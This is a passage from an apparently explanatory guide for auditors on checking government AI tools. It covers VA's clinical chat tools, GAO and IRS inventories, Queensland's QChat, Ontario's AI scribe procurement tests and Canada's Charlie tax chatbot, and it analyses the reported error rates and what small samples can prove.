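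The main finding was that VA had not classified either chat tool as high-impact, so the safeguards did not apply. Yet it had classified its dedicated scribe, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact, and the inspectors pointed out that most of the shared clinical prompts had a similar function. VA knew about its chat tools, and MeriTalk described VA GPT as one of the most prominent entries in the department's 2025 inventory. According to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services* (Oliverio, 2026), VA classified 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, including the chatbot that helps veterans find information on its website.

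VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility. The inspectors called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, whereas these tools combine and transform sources into new content, such as a medical record entry drafted from a transcript. The inspectors were right. A doctor can check a search result by opening the page, but checking a line in a draft note requires remembering the conversation or going back through the transcript. The comparison was also odd because neither tool could search the web at the time of the review.

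VA had a better argument. One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to push risk management ["down to the lowest reasonable level"], and OMB does tell agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation. Treating every use of Copilot Chat as high-impact would burden staff who only want help with an email. The inspectors answered that the same memorandum requires precautions in proportion to the risk. And since OMB's high-impact category applies to uses of AI, VA could have included note-writing in it without including emails.

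The inspectors finished their analysis on 5 February 2026, two months before OMB's deadline for documenting the safeguards, so they could not have reported a missed deadline even if VA had classed the tools as high-impact. They found instead that, under VA's approach, the deadline would never apply to the tools.

### Notes that nobody can trace

VA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. They could infer almost nothing from this about how often the chat tools caused harm, because the form had no category for AI. If a patient received the wrong dose because of a chat tool's faulty summary, a safety manager would probably have filed the case by its outcome, as a medication error. The department's patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the list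 of causes, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision.

The notes carried no label showing that AI had written them. If VA discovered that a popular prompt tended to drop allergies from summaries, it could warn staff to stop using the prompt, but it would have no reliable way to find the patients whose records were already wrong. A label recording the tool, date and prompt would let VA search for those patients. It would also let auditors draw a sample of AI-written notes.

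VA OIG's inspectors found that the AI teams had not coordinated with the patient safety centre when they introduced the chat tools for clinical use. The inspectors' earlier interim memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had reported that there was no formal way to track the risks.

The inspectors cited Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written clinical documentation to show that the risk was real. The study found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. Of these errors, 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions were serious enough to affect diagnosis or management if nobody corrected them. These figures make the danger plausible, but the rates at VA could be several times higher or lower, because the study used different prompts from those of VA's clinicians and the inspectors themselves stress that errors depend heavily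 on the prompt.

The inspectors recommended that the health system define which clinical uses of the tools are permissible, evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the tools, and bring AI into its patient safety programmes. VA agreed in principle with the first recommendation and agreed with the other two, with a target date of April 2027 for all three. The second recommendation is quite weak as worded, since VA could evaluate the safeguards and decide against them. But VA went further in its reply and promised guidance under which general-purpose tools would be assessed for performance before clinical use and monitored afterwards.

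Auditors should also track whether the scribe moves beyond the pilot stage. The inspectors described it as a pilot with safeguards, but *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reported in September that VA was seeking an enterprise contract to extend its use. OMB's exemption for pilots no longer applies once a tool is in general use, so an auditor could then reasonably ask for the full set of documents.

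### Counting entries in an inventory

GAO has used inventories as evidence on a larger scale. For a review published in July 2025, it examined the AI inventories of 11 federal agencies and found that reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all reported uses of AI nearly doubled, from 571 to 1,110. GAO identified the generative uses from their names and summaries, then asked the agencies to check its classifications. VA didn't reply in time, so GAO relied on its own reading of VA's entries.

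The ninefold rise is in the number of inventory entries, which does not measure use. Of the 282 entries, 159 were still being considered, bought or developed, and agencies had retired some of the other 123. An entry can represent a tool with five users or five million. GAO judged the data reliable enough for a general overview, which seems right, but nobody could use them to estimate how many people received a wrong answer.

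GAO also asked 12 agencies about their difficulties with generative AI. Officials at ten said that existing federal policy could hinder their use of it, while officials at five mentioned biased outputs or hallucinations. These counts don't show that policy is the bigger problem, because officials deal with the rules every time they buy software but may be unaware of bad outputs if their agency has never measured its chatbot's error rate.

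The second review, in March 2026, was a performance audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) under the Yellow Book. GAO tested the inventory as well as reading it, checking whether staff had filled in the required fields and whether the dates were consistent. It also searched other documents for AI that the inventory lacked and interviewed the officials responsible for the inventory.

The IRS's AI inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO found a problem in 62 entries. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development. Some tools were missing from the inventory, including several that criminal investigators used to gather information online. GAO had found earlier that the inventory also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. The IRS officials in charge of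 that contract said they hadn't known the service used AI.

Many departments probably have cases like that last one. Procurement staff told GAO that contracts describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology that will produce it. They had not reviewed existing contracts for AI, although an official who had piloted keyword searches thought the approach was feasible. An audit office could run such a search itself, using "chatbot", "transcription" and "virtual assistant" as well as "artificial intelligence", then ask the owner of each matching contract what the software does.

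GAO attributed many of the poor entries to missing quality controls and, in part, to staff cuts. The IRS's AI governance team had lost over three quarters of its people, including contractors, and had suspended its reviews of the inventory in early 2025. Auditors can learn from interviews why a control stopped. Without interviews, GAO might have recommended a review process that the IRS had already designed but could no longer staff. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to plan for the AI skills it lacked.

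The IRS inventory also included 11 voice bots and two chatbots for the public, which handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from over 5 million the year before. The inventory covers all kinds of AI, so the bots may not have been language models. GAO set out to examine how the IRS used AI, the quality of its inventory and its management of AI investments, not the accuracy of the bots' answers. Even if the inventory had been perfect, the bots could have given taxpayers wrong answers in 1% of sessions, or about 250,000.

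### QChat in Queensland

Australia's state auditors have begun similar work. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers the state's AI policy and two systems that the state transport department uses. One recognises images of drivers who may be holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt, so it isn't a language model. The other, QChat, is a generative assistant that the state's customer services department built for government employees. It can summarise documents, draft messages and help with policy analysis.

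The auditors examined the controls and usage figures for QChat and did not report an error rate for its answers. Government employees had 383,000 conversations with it between February 2024 and June 2025, about 72,000 of them in the transport department. That department had no inventory of its AI systems and no governance arrangements for QChat. The department had access to a dashboard of staff activity but wasn't using it to monitor staff or spot new risks. Few staff had taken its training course on generative AI.

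Each department can give QChat its own standing instructions, such as current facts about how the department is organised. The auditors found that the transport department had not written any, and reasoned that doing so could make answers more accurate and reduce the risk of misleading guidance. This is a sensible inference, but nobody can know how many errors the instructions would prevent without testing QChat before and after someone adds them.

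The department had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy required for either system. Both systems were older than the policy, which dates from September 2024, but the department had had 12 months to comply by the time of the audit. It had assessed QChat's information security in August 2024 but had not put in place all the controls the assessment recommended. Checking whether a department followed its own recommendations is one of the more useful things an auditor can do with documents, because officials can hardly call that criterion unreasonable.

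| Check | VA's chat tools | QChat in Queensland's transport department |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | VA GPT listed; Copilot Chat among the commercial products disclosed | No departmental inventory of AI |
| Risk class | Not classed as high-impact | No full ethical risk assessment |
| Testing | High-impact testing rules not applied; no central evaluation of prompts | Regular testing by the department that runs QChat |
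| Monitoring | No measure of clinical use | Dashboard available but not used |
| Incident reporting | No category for AI, no label on AI-written notes | Recommended controls, including a process for breaches, not all in place |

The camera system shows that a review of controls can include evidence about performance if the department collects it. The transport department's contract set accuracy targets for the supplier, and people checked each possible offence before anyone received a fine. The auditors reported that in 2024 the AI reduced the number of cases needing human review at the supplier by 98.7%, to 2.7 million.

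For QChat they had much less information. In October 2025, a member of a parliamentary committee asked the auditor-general, Rachel Vagg, how the assistant had affected services, whether it was creating efficiencies and whether there were concerns about incorrect information. "I do not know the answer to that yet," she replied, according to Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025). She was answering several questions at once, not just the one about accuracy. She said her recommendations were about controls on appropriate use, and that a later audit would look at the benefits of AI.

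The committee's chair also raised the concern that departments might adopt AI "by osmosis" because it comes with other software. Vagg agreed that inventories should cover such components. American rules are looser and let agencies leave some common commercial products out of their inventories. An auditor who looks only for systems with "AI" in the name will miss an assistant added to a word processor in a software update.

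### What a missing control proves

Auditors can prove that a control is missing more conclusively than they can prove most things about a language model. Whether VA classed its chat tools as high-impact doesn't depend on how the question is worded, and the answer stays the same when the supplier replaces the model. Copilot Chat, one of VA's tools, gained web search between the review and its publication. That would have made any measured error rate harder to interpret, but it didn't affect the finding about classification.

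This kind of review is also fairly quick, and it needs no access to the model. The VA inspectors took less than four months from start to final analysis, including more than three weeks lost to a government shutdown. A small audit office with no technical staff may have no other way to cover dozens of systems in a year.

However, the same evidence can't show that a tool's answers are wrong. VA GPT quite possibly writes better notes than the scribe, despite the scribe's safeguards. Neither the department nor the inspectors had the data to find out. An audit office that has only reviewed controls should therefore report that the department does not know whether the notes are accurate, and should not claim that they are unsafe.

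Good controls don't prove that a system is accurate either. The invented housing benefit chatbot could pass all five checks and still give the wrong deadline to people who had been in hospital.

Departments may also respond to such audits with paperwork, because recommendations to adopt a policy or complete an assessment are easy to accept and mark as done. Auditors would do better to recommend a result that someone has to measure, such as the share of AI-drafted notes in which a clinician finds a serious error, reported every quarter for each tool. The department would need most of the missing controls to produce that number, and the auditors could check it when they returned.

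In some cases, auditors could add a small test with little extra work. The VA inspectors already had 56 of the clinicians' shared prompts for writing notes. They also used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence, with prompts that colleagues had evaluated, and checked its output against the originals. They could have run ten of the clinicians' prompts on a few invented consultations and checked the draft notes in the same way. This would not have given them an error rate for the whole health system, but if they had found even one missing allergy, VA's leaders would have had more difficulty responding with a comparison to search engines.

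## Re-examining tests that someone else ran: the Ontario audit of AI scribes

Unlike the VA inspectors, auditors in the Canadian province of Ontario had test results to examine. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, had tested AI scribes before putting them on a list of approved products for doctors. Clinicians had found errors in the notes from all 20 approved vendors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) made those results public on 12 May. The auditors re-examined the tests but did not run any of the scribes themselves.

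This performance audit examined how the whole provincial government managed AI, including AI scribes. The auditors obtained reasonable assurance, the higher of two levels, for their conclusions about the government's processes, including that the agencies had not evaluated the scribes comprehensively. They gave no assurance about how often a scribe gets a note wrong.

### Two recordings and 20 vendors

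Supply Ontario designed the competition in consultation with the health ministry, the provincial agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. The winners joined a list of vendors from which clinics could buy scribes at a discount, but clinics could still buy other products.

The competition had two stages. In the first, vendors declared that their products met requirements such as having security controls and generating comprehensive notes. In the second, which included the accuracy test, evaluators scored the bids.

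For that test, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes on their own premises and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that they had not edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed whether each note summarized the consultation accurately and completely. The auditors later read the evaluators' comments and sorted the errors into three kinds.

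This is a weaker check than re-performance because the auditors don't describe marking any of the notes again. They therefore relied on the evaluators having marked the notes carefully.

The evaluators worked for two of the programme's partners, which wanted it to succeed, so their criticisms are more believable than praise would have been. The minister responsible later argued about what the errors meant but accepted that they had occurred.

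### What the evaluators found

Nine of the 20 scribes (45%) hallucinated. Some added steps to the treatment plan, such as a blood test or a referral for therapy, that nobody in the recording had mentioned. The evaluators also found notes containing the phrase "no masses found", although nobody had discussed masses in the recordings. This fabrication is particularly dangerous because a later doctor may assume that someone has already examined the patient.

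Twelve of the 20 scribes (60%) recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. All 20 worked from the same two recordings, so a single drug name that was hard to make out could account for all 12 errors. The result therefore doesn't show that scribes get 60% of prescriptions wrong.

Omissions were the most common problem. Of the 20 scribes, 17 (85%) missed key details about the patients' mental health in at least one of the two tests, including six (30%) that did so in both. The other 11 missed such details in only one test. Each scribe produced two notes, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) had such an omission (11 + 2 × 6).

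For omissions, the auditors' chart of inaccuracies shows only the six vendors that failed twice. The auditors set no such condition for hallucinations or wrong drugs, so the chart makes omissions look like the rarest of the three errors. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting where the auditor general presented her findings, likewise gives the share of vendors with omissions as 30%, but that is only the share that failed twice.

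The six also may not be worse products than the others. If every scribe had the same 58% chance of missing something in each note, six or seven of the 20 would be expected to do so twice by chance alone.

These figures all count vendors, so a scribe that invented one blood test counts the same as a scribe that invented five things. The evaluators marked only the finished notes, so the figures also don't show whether an error began in the transcript or in the summary, which a vendor would need to know before it could fix the problem.

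### How a scribe could score zero on accuracy and pass

The evaluators' comments fed into a score out of 530. The table combines the sub-criteria for system security, which the auditors list separately.

| Criterion | Maximum score | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| System security, including risk assessments and outside audit reports | 93 | 55 |
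| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Business, such as training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy was worth less than 4% of the total points. A presence in Ontario, including the location of the vendor's headquarters, was worth nearly eight times as much. Vendors could also earn 53 points by accepting the agency's standard contract without changes.

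The pass mark was 371, or 70% of the total, and no single criterion had a minimum score. A bidder could therefore score zero on accuracy (20 points), system security (93) and bias controls (10) and still reach 407. (The auditors' main table splits security into lines of 63, 10 and 20 points, so anyone who subtracts only the first of these will get 437.)

The weights matter even if no approved vendor was that bad. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, so it would still have passed, with 393, if it had scored zero for accuracy. A vendor with no presence in Ontario lost 159 of the 530 points, which left exactly the 371 it needed to pass. It could have submitted two perfect notes and still failed by losing one point on pricing.

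Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave these factors enough. The argument has some merit, because an agency can reasonably exclude unsafe products in a first stage and choose among the rest in a second. The clinical format score also covered whether vendors monitored and improved their scribes' accuracy. But vendors attested to their own compliance in the first stage, so the 20-point test was the main time anyone outside the vendor checked what the scribes wrote.

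The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future, which matters more than the weights. If accuracy had been worth 100 points and the pass mark had stayed at 70%, a bidder with zero for accuracy and full marks elsewhere would still have passed, scoring 510 out of 610 against a pass mark of 427. A minimum accuracy score would exclude that bidder whatever the weight, although its usefulness would depend on how well the test measured accuracy.

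This is probably the strongest part of the audit, and any audit office could copy it with a scoring sheet and a calculator. It doesn't depend on the quality of the two recordings, because Supply Ontario could have run an excellent accuracy test and still approved scribes that did badly on it.

### Taking the vendor's word

The auditors criticised Supply Ontario for not requiring live demonstrations. An unobserved vendor could run a recording through its scribe several times and submit the best note, or correct the note by hand. If a scribe records the wrong drug 60% of the time, a vendor that runs it three times on the same recording has a 78% chance of getting at least one note with the right drug (1 − 0.6³), assuming each run is independent. The vendor could submit that note and truthfully sign the statement that nobody had edited it.

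The auditors reported this as a risk and did not accuse any vendor of doing it. If any vendors did it, they would have hidden errors from the evaluators, so the lack of supervision can't explain why the evaluators found so many. But the approved scribes may have been worse than their notes suggested.

Live demonstrations are practical even for a large programme. At the meeting that the C.D. Howe Institute summarised, Krista Balenko of Canada Health Infoway described a national scheme to fund scribes for up to 10,000 clinicians. An advisory group set the scheme's requirements and took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations.

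Supply Ontario also relied on vendors' statements about security. Bidders had to supply security documents or say when they could. All 20 approved vendors declared that they had the necessary documents, but 11 supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and five supplied no assessments of threats and privacy risks. The agency accepted vendors' confirmation that they stored patients' data in Canada and did not ask for evidence.

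OntarioMD's web page *AI scribes* gives doctors a more confident account, stating that the vendors and products "have met provincial requirements" for clinical functions, privacy and secure storage. A doctor could easily take this to mean that someone independent had checked.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use scribes and study health technology, consider the reliance on vendors' own information the audit's most significant finding, ahead of the hallucinations. They add in *If AI scribes were the test run* (Healthy Debate, 2026) that journalists had caught one approved vendor using testimonials from doctors who didn't exist. They are probably right, because the next version of a scribe may hallucinate less, but an agency that accepts vendors' statements will know just as little about the next product it buys.

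The evaluation of bias had the same problem. Supply Ontario's page about the arrangement, *Tender-20123*, lists the ability to process diverse accents as a requirement. But the auditors found that Supply Ontario had asked vendors only to describe how they controlled bias, not to provide test results. A scribe that mistranscribes patients with strong accents will produce worse notes for them, and a description of the vendor's procedures won't reveal this.

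Elsewhere in the audit, the auditors found a similar failure in a system that isn't a language model. Ontario's Document Verification Service confirms people's identities by matching a live video of their face. The auditors read two test reports from its vendor. In the 2022 report, the vendor itself described its group of 214 people as "too small". For the 2023 report, it had tested fake-face detection on only two age groups, 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged either report.

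The auditors found this by comparing the vendor's reports with the government's directive on AI, which calls for testing with representative data. This comparison required no expertise in face matching. An auditor can check a chatbot supplier's test report the same way, by listing the groups of people and the rules that the service covers and seeing which of them never appear in the test questions.

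### What the auditors left unexamined

The test had other weaknesses that the auditors mention only in passing or not at all. The most obvious is that it used only two recordings, which can show that a scribe makes a certain kind of error but are too few to estimate reliably how often. Both simulated patients also had mental health issues, so the results may be a poor guide to notes about a broken wrist or a child's vaccination.

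Each vendor also submitted only one note per recording. Since a scribe's output varies from run to run, that note may have been better or worse than the scribe's usual output. Five notes per recording, generated in front of the evaluators, would have shown which errors a scribe made consistently.

The evaluators had no notes written by people for comparison, so the test cannot show that scribes are less accurate than doctors. A doctor typing from memory at the end of a clinic might also have left out some of the mental health details. Supply Ontario could have asked ten doctors to write notes on the same consultations and mixed these with the scribes' notes before marking. Even without that comparison, the test can show that a scribe made an error, such as recording the wrong drug.

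Finally, the auditors did not see how later versions of the scribes performed. They don't give the date of the test. Critics date it to 2024, and it must have happened before 27 April 2025, when the approved list took effect. The C.D. Howe Institute refers to "subsequent testing" and applies the findings to tools in use through summer 2025, but the errors the audit reports come from the bidding stage.

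Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, objected mainly that the test was old. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), he called it "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated and said the auditors had examined only the procurement, not current use. He was right about the scope, and newer scribes may well be much better. But clinics can buy from the list until at least April 2028, so the province is still relying on that procurement. When Supply Ontario (2026) reopened the list in January 2026, only new vendors could apply, so the reopening did not lead to a new test of the original 20.

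The auditors might have settled the question with fairly little work. Their audit ran until November 2025, several months after the list took effect. They could have run five new recordings three times each through the current version of all 20 scribes, which would have produced 300 notes. Clinicians could have marked these in 50 hours, at ten minutes a note. The recordings would have needed to be new because vendors already had the original two and could have adjusted their products to handle them.

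### Whether a doctor's review makes the errors harmless

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, responded on the day of publication. According to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME, he said that the errors had arisen only in testing, "not actually in operational use with doctors", and that medical practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision.

His first reply is correct about where the errors came from. The audit contains no evidence of an error in a real patient's record, so the headline of Wilkins's article, *Doctors’ AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*, goes further than the auditors did.

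But the products were in use. Supply Ontario had offered the approved scribes to clinicians the previous June (*Enhancing Patient Care*, 2025), and Wilkins reports the auditor general's figure of about 5,000 Ontario doctors using scribes. Shelley Spence, the auditor general, told reporters her own doctor had used one during a recent visit. Crawford himself said doctors using scribes were saving five to seven hours a week. An error found before a purchase is a reason to check whether the vendor has fixed it before patients are exposed. Neither the minister nor the auditors produced evidence that anyone had checked.

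Many doctors agree with the minister's second reply. Glauser interviewed several for *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* who stressed that physicians are responsible for checking every note. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, compared this to checking dictation. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, described correcting a note that listed a patient from Iran as being from Iraq, and another that listed a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as a non-drinker.

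These examples show that review can work, but also that scribes still made mistakes in real clinics. Doctors can only describe the mistakes they noticed, and omissions, the most common error in Ontario's test, are the hardest to notice.

The auditors did consider doctors' duty to review AI-generated notes, though some physicians complained that they had ignored it. They reported that OntarioMD had issued guidelines on checking notes by hand, but criticized the lack of a requirement that scribes make doctors confirm they had done so. Supply Ontario required only that clinicians be able to review and edit notes, not that they do so.

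Some products may make it easier to skip the review. Supply Ontario's *Vendor Feature Matrix Tender 20123 V1*, a table that helps clinics compare products, has a row for notes that go into the patient's record automatically "with no action needed". It ticks this feature for 11 of 18 vendors. The description may mean only that the doctor doesn't have to copy and paste a note after approving it. An auditor could find out by asking each vendor to demonstrate what happens if the doctor does nothing.

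The auditors recommended requiring doctors to sign off on their notes. This would remind doctors to check the notes and leave a record of who accepted them, but a busy doctor could still tick the box without reading. Doctors may also be reading their notes without this requirement. The minister's assurance relies on a professional duty, and nobody in the dispute offered data on how well doctors carry it out.

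Even a low rate of missed errors adds up across a province. Suppose that 5,000 doctors each produce 20 notes a day with a scribe, that 2% of the drafts name the wrong drug, and that doctors catch 95% of these errors. The wrong drug would still appear in 100 notes a day. These figures are invented, but Ontario needs the real ones to judge whether the minister is right. The time savings he mentioned don't show how many errors remain, and a doctor can save more time by reading less carefully.

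Auditors would find it hard to measure how well doctors' review catches errors from clinics' own files, because Supply Ontario wants scribes to destroy their notes once the doctor has reviewed and uploaded them. Instead, auditors could have doctors listen to the two consultations from the procurement test and correct the scribes' 40 notes as they would in a clinic. The evaluators have already identified the errors in those notes, so the auditors would only have to count how many remained.

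## Putting questions to the system: auditors as test users

Ontario's auditors relied on notes that other people had collected and marked. Anyone can question a public chatbot, so an audit office can run its own test. Canada's federal auditor general did this with Charlie, the national tax agency's chatbot, and reported in October 2025 that it had answered two out of six questions correctly. Charlie was not a language model at the time, and six questions are very few. But the method would work just as well on a generative chatbot, and the 167 phone calls in the same audit are an example of how to use it on a larger scale.

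### How the test works

The auditors first write questions that a citizen might ask, and invent enough background for each one to answer follow-up questions from the chatbot. They write the reference answers before they see any replies. Then they put the questions to the chatbot on the public website, without a special login or help from the supplier. They use the public version because a separate test version could have different standing instructions or source pages.

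The auditors ask each question in a new session, because a generative chatbot may take earlier messages into account. They save the date and time, the exact wording of the question and the full reply, including its links. If they saved only an incorrect sentence, officials could object that the next one corrected it. Someone then marks each reply against its reference answer.

The wording of the questions can affect the result. The Canada Revenue Agency, in *CRA's online chat services*, advises people to ask its current chatbot "When are individual taxes due?" rather than "When are taxes due?" Auditors who always follow this advice will measure the chatbot at its best. Auditors could instead ask half their questions in the vaguer form and report the two results separately.

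Auditors should also keep the questions and dates secret until the test is over. The chatbot will respond to them as it would to any other user, but staff who knew the questions could fix the relevant pages beforehand.

### Six questions for Charlie

The Canadian test was a small part of a performance audit of the tax agency's telephone service. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2025) reports that the auditors used six tax-related questions, two each about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, while other AI tools publicly available online answered five.

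Charlie was then a chatbot that answered from "pre-determined scripts", according to *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (CFJC Today, 2025), a Canadian Press story. The agency had announced it in 2020. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, National Post, 2025) reported that people had asked it more than 18 million questions since then.

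Auditor General Karen Hogan explained part of the result to a parliamentary committee. She said that Charlie struggled with business questions because it contained only general information about personal income tax (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*). At least two of the six questions were therefore outside its range, and the two about benefits may have been too.

Citizens were asking similar questions, which weakens any objection from officials that the test questions were unfair. The agency's own figures, which Nardi reports, include thousands of interactions about business income tax in 2025. A business owner who gets no useful answer is badly served, whatever the designers intended. The distinction between a missing topic and a false answer matters more for the remedy, since the first needs new content and the second needs correcting.

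The auditors did not publish the questions, the replies, the date of the test or the names of the other tools. Readers can't tell whether Charlie gave false information four times or sometimes just failed to help. The difference matters because a taxpayer given a false deadline could face a penalty, while one given an unhelpful reply might only have to make a phone call. The headline on Nardi's article, which calls the chatbot "wrong most of the time", doesn't distinguish false replies from unhelpful ones.

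Because Charlie was scripted, the auditors could have settled this by reading all its stored answers. They would then have needed test questions only to check whether Charlie matched each question to the right answer.

The audit also led to no recommendation about Charlie. The recommendation on accuracy covers how the agency evaluates and coaches its phone staff. When a committee member asked whether the agency should replace the chatbot, Hogan said that was for management to decide. She was right not to choose the agency's software, but she could have recommended that the agency measure and publish the accuracy of whichever chatbot it used. Her office could then have checked at follow-up whether the agency had done so.

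### What two out of six can prove

Two out of six is 33%, but a chatbot with a very different true accuracy could easily get that score. The exact 95% interval, the range of true rates that the result doesn't rule out by the usual convention, runs from about 4% to 78%. For the other tools' five out of six, it runs from about 36% to 99.6%. Even these ranges understate the uncertainty, because they assume that the six questions were a random draw from everything people ask.

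Because the chatbots answered the same questions, it is better to compare them question by question than to compare the two intervals. A question that both got right, or both got wrong, doesn't help show which is better, so only the questions on which they differed count. With scores of two and five, either the other tools won on three questions and Charlie on none, or the other tools won on four and Charlie on one.

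If the chatbots were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to win when they differed. A split at least as lopsided as three to nil would then happen 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), and one at least as lopsided as four to one would happen 37.5% of the time. The auditors cannot rule out chance in either case.

The comparison shows that free tools correctly answered at least three tax questions that the agency's chatbot could not. That is embarrassing for the agency and a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that taxpayers should use the free tools instead. The auditors also give one score for several tools, so readers don't know whether each tool got five right.

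A test this small can still refute a claim of very high accuracy. Nardi reports that the agency told Parliament that Charlie's measured accuracy had been 70% for a period. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would get two or fewer answers right out of six in about 7% of such tests, so the auditors' result casts some doubt on the figure without disproving it. If the agency had claimed 90%, a chatbot that accurate would do this badly in only about one in 800 tests.

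In another exchange recorded by openparliament.ca, a member of parliament used Charlie's result to ask whether all government AI was wrong most of the time. The minister, Evan Solomon, declined to infer one system's results from another's. He was right, especially because Charlie was a scripted chatbot and many newer systems use language models.

### The 167 phone calls

The auditors put far more work into testing the agency's human staff. Between February and May 2025 they made 167 calls, 150 to the general lines and 17 to a line for northern Canada. They asked general questions that didn't require access to a taxpayer's account, and marked the answers separately for accuracy and completeness.

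| Subject of the call | Accurate | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

The second column would be just as useful for a chatbot. If every complete answer about benefits was also accurate, 23% of the answers were accurate but incomplete. If the auditors had given each answer a single mark, they would have had to count these incomplete answers as either successes or failures. They did not publish a completeness score for Charlie, but they noted that its replies tended to be brief and give little context.

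At the same hearing, according to openparliament.ca, Hogan said that Charlie's 33% was better than people could expect if they phoned with general questions. This is true only of individual taxes. Charlie's six questions were spread evenly over the three subjects, so the fairer comparison is with the phone staff's average of 17%, 56% and 54%, which is 42%. The phone staff did slightly better, but the difference means very little because Charlie was asked only six questions.

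### The tax agency's objections

The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings but objected to how people were interpreting the 17%. In its November 2025 *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training*, the agency pointed out that general enquiries make up only about 20% of its calls. The rest concern a particular taxpayer's account. Its own reviewers, who check more than 100,000 recorded calls a year, had found that staff gave accurate information 92% of the time.

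General enquiries make up only a fifth of calls, and the auditors reported that staff did much better on most account questions. But staff answered over 10 million calls in 2024–25, so a fifth is still about two million. The objection also doesn't apply to the chatbots, because Charlie could answer only general questions and its replacement has the same limit.

The agency's 92% is also hard to reconcile with the auditors' results. If four fifths of the reviewed calls were about accounts, staff would have needed to get 60% of the general enquiries right to reach 92% overall, even if they answered every account call perfectly. That 60% is above the auditors' figure for all three subjects. Either the auditors asked harder questions than most callers do, or the agency's reviewers marked more generously.

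The agency also argued that general enquiries are harder because the answers often depend on people's circumstances and on changing rules. This applies to test questions too. If auditors ask whether they can claim a credit and give no details, there may be no single right answer. They can solve this by deciding the caller's income, family and residence beforehand. A good reply would then either ask for the relevant detail or explain how the answer depends on it. A reply that ignores that detail is wrong for some callers, so auditors can reasonably mark it wrong.

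The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, objected to the size of the sample. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026), he described the test as "50 calls out of 32 million" and invited people at home to do the math. The math doesn't help him much. The precision of a random sample depends on how many calls are in it, and hardly at all on how many calls the agency receives. With eight or nine accurate answers in 50 calls, the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 31%, and even 31% would be a very poor result. (No whole number out of 50 gives exactly 17%, so the auditors may have counted slightly differently.)

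The number of different questions would have been a better target for objection. The auditors say they asked a maximum of five, but not whether that means per call or in total. If they asked many agents the same few questions, they have good evidence of how the agency handles those questions but little about the hundreds of others that callers ask. They may also have chosen difficult ones, since the same auditors listened to recordings of real calls and found that staff got half of the general questions about individual taxes right.

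An auditor learns more about a chatbot service as a whole by asking 50 different questions than by asking one question 50 times, which shows how consistently the chatbot answers that question.

The auditors could have avoided some of the argument by publishing the number of calls on each subject. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), which contains its prepared remarks for the first hearing, wrongly describes all 167 calls as enquiries from individuals. The agency gave the correct figure of 50 a month later. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #11 for Public Accounts* records that the agency's commissioner, Bob Hamilton, called the 17% "concerning" at the first hearing but contrasted it with 94% accuracy on account questions.

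### Posing as taxpayers

An American audit office has used the same method face to face to test human staff rather than AI. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS, which runs over 360 walk-in centers where staff help people with their taxes. In early 2025, auditors posing as taxpayers made 91 unannounced visits to 82 of these centers. TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026), published that June, reports the results.

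On each visit, the auditor asked one of three questions:

- whether someone can get their share of a joint refund when the IRS has used the couple's refund to pay a spouse's old tax debt
- whether someone who bought a home and soon had to sell it to relocate for work owes tax on the sale
- whether a parent can claim a credit for a dependent's college tuition

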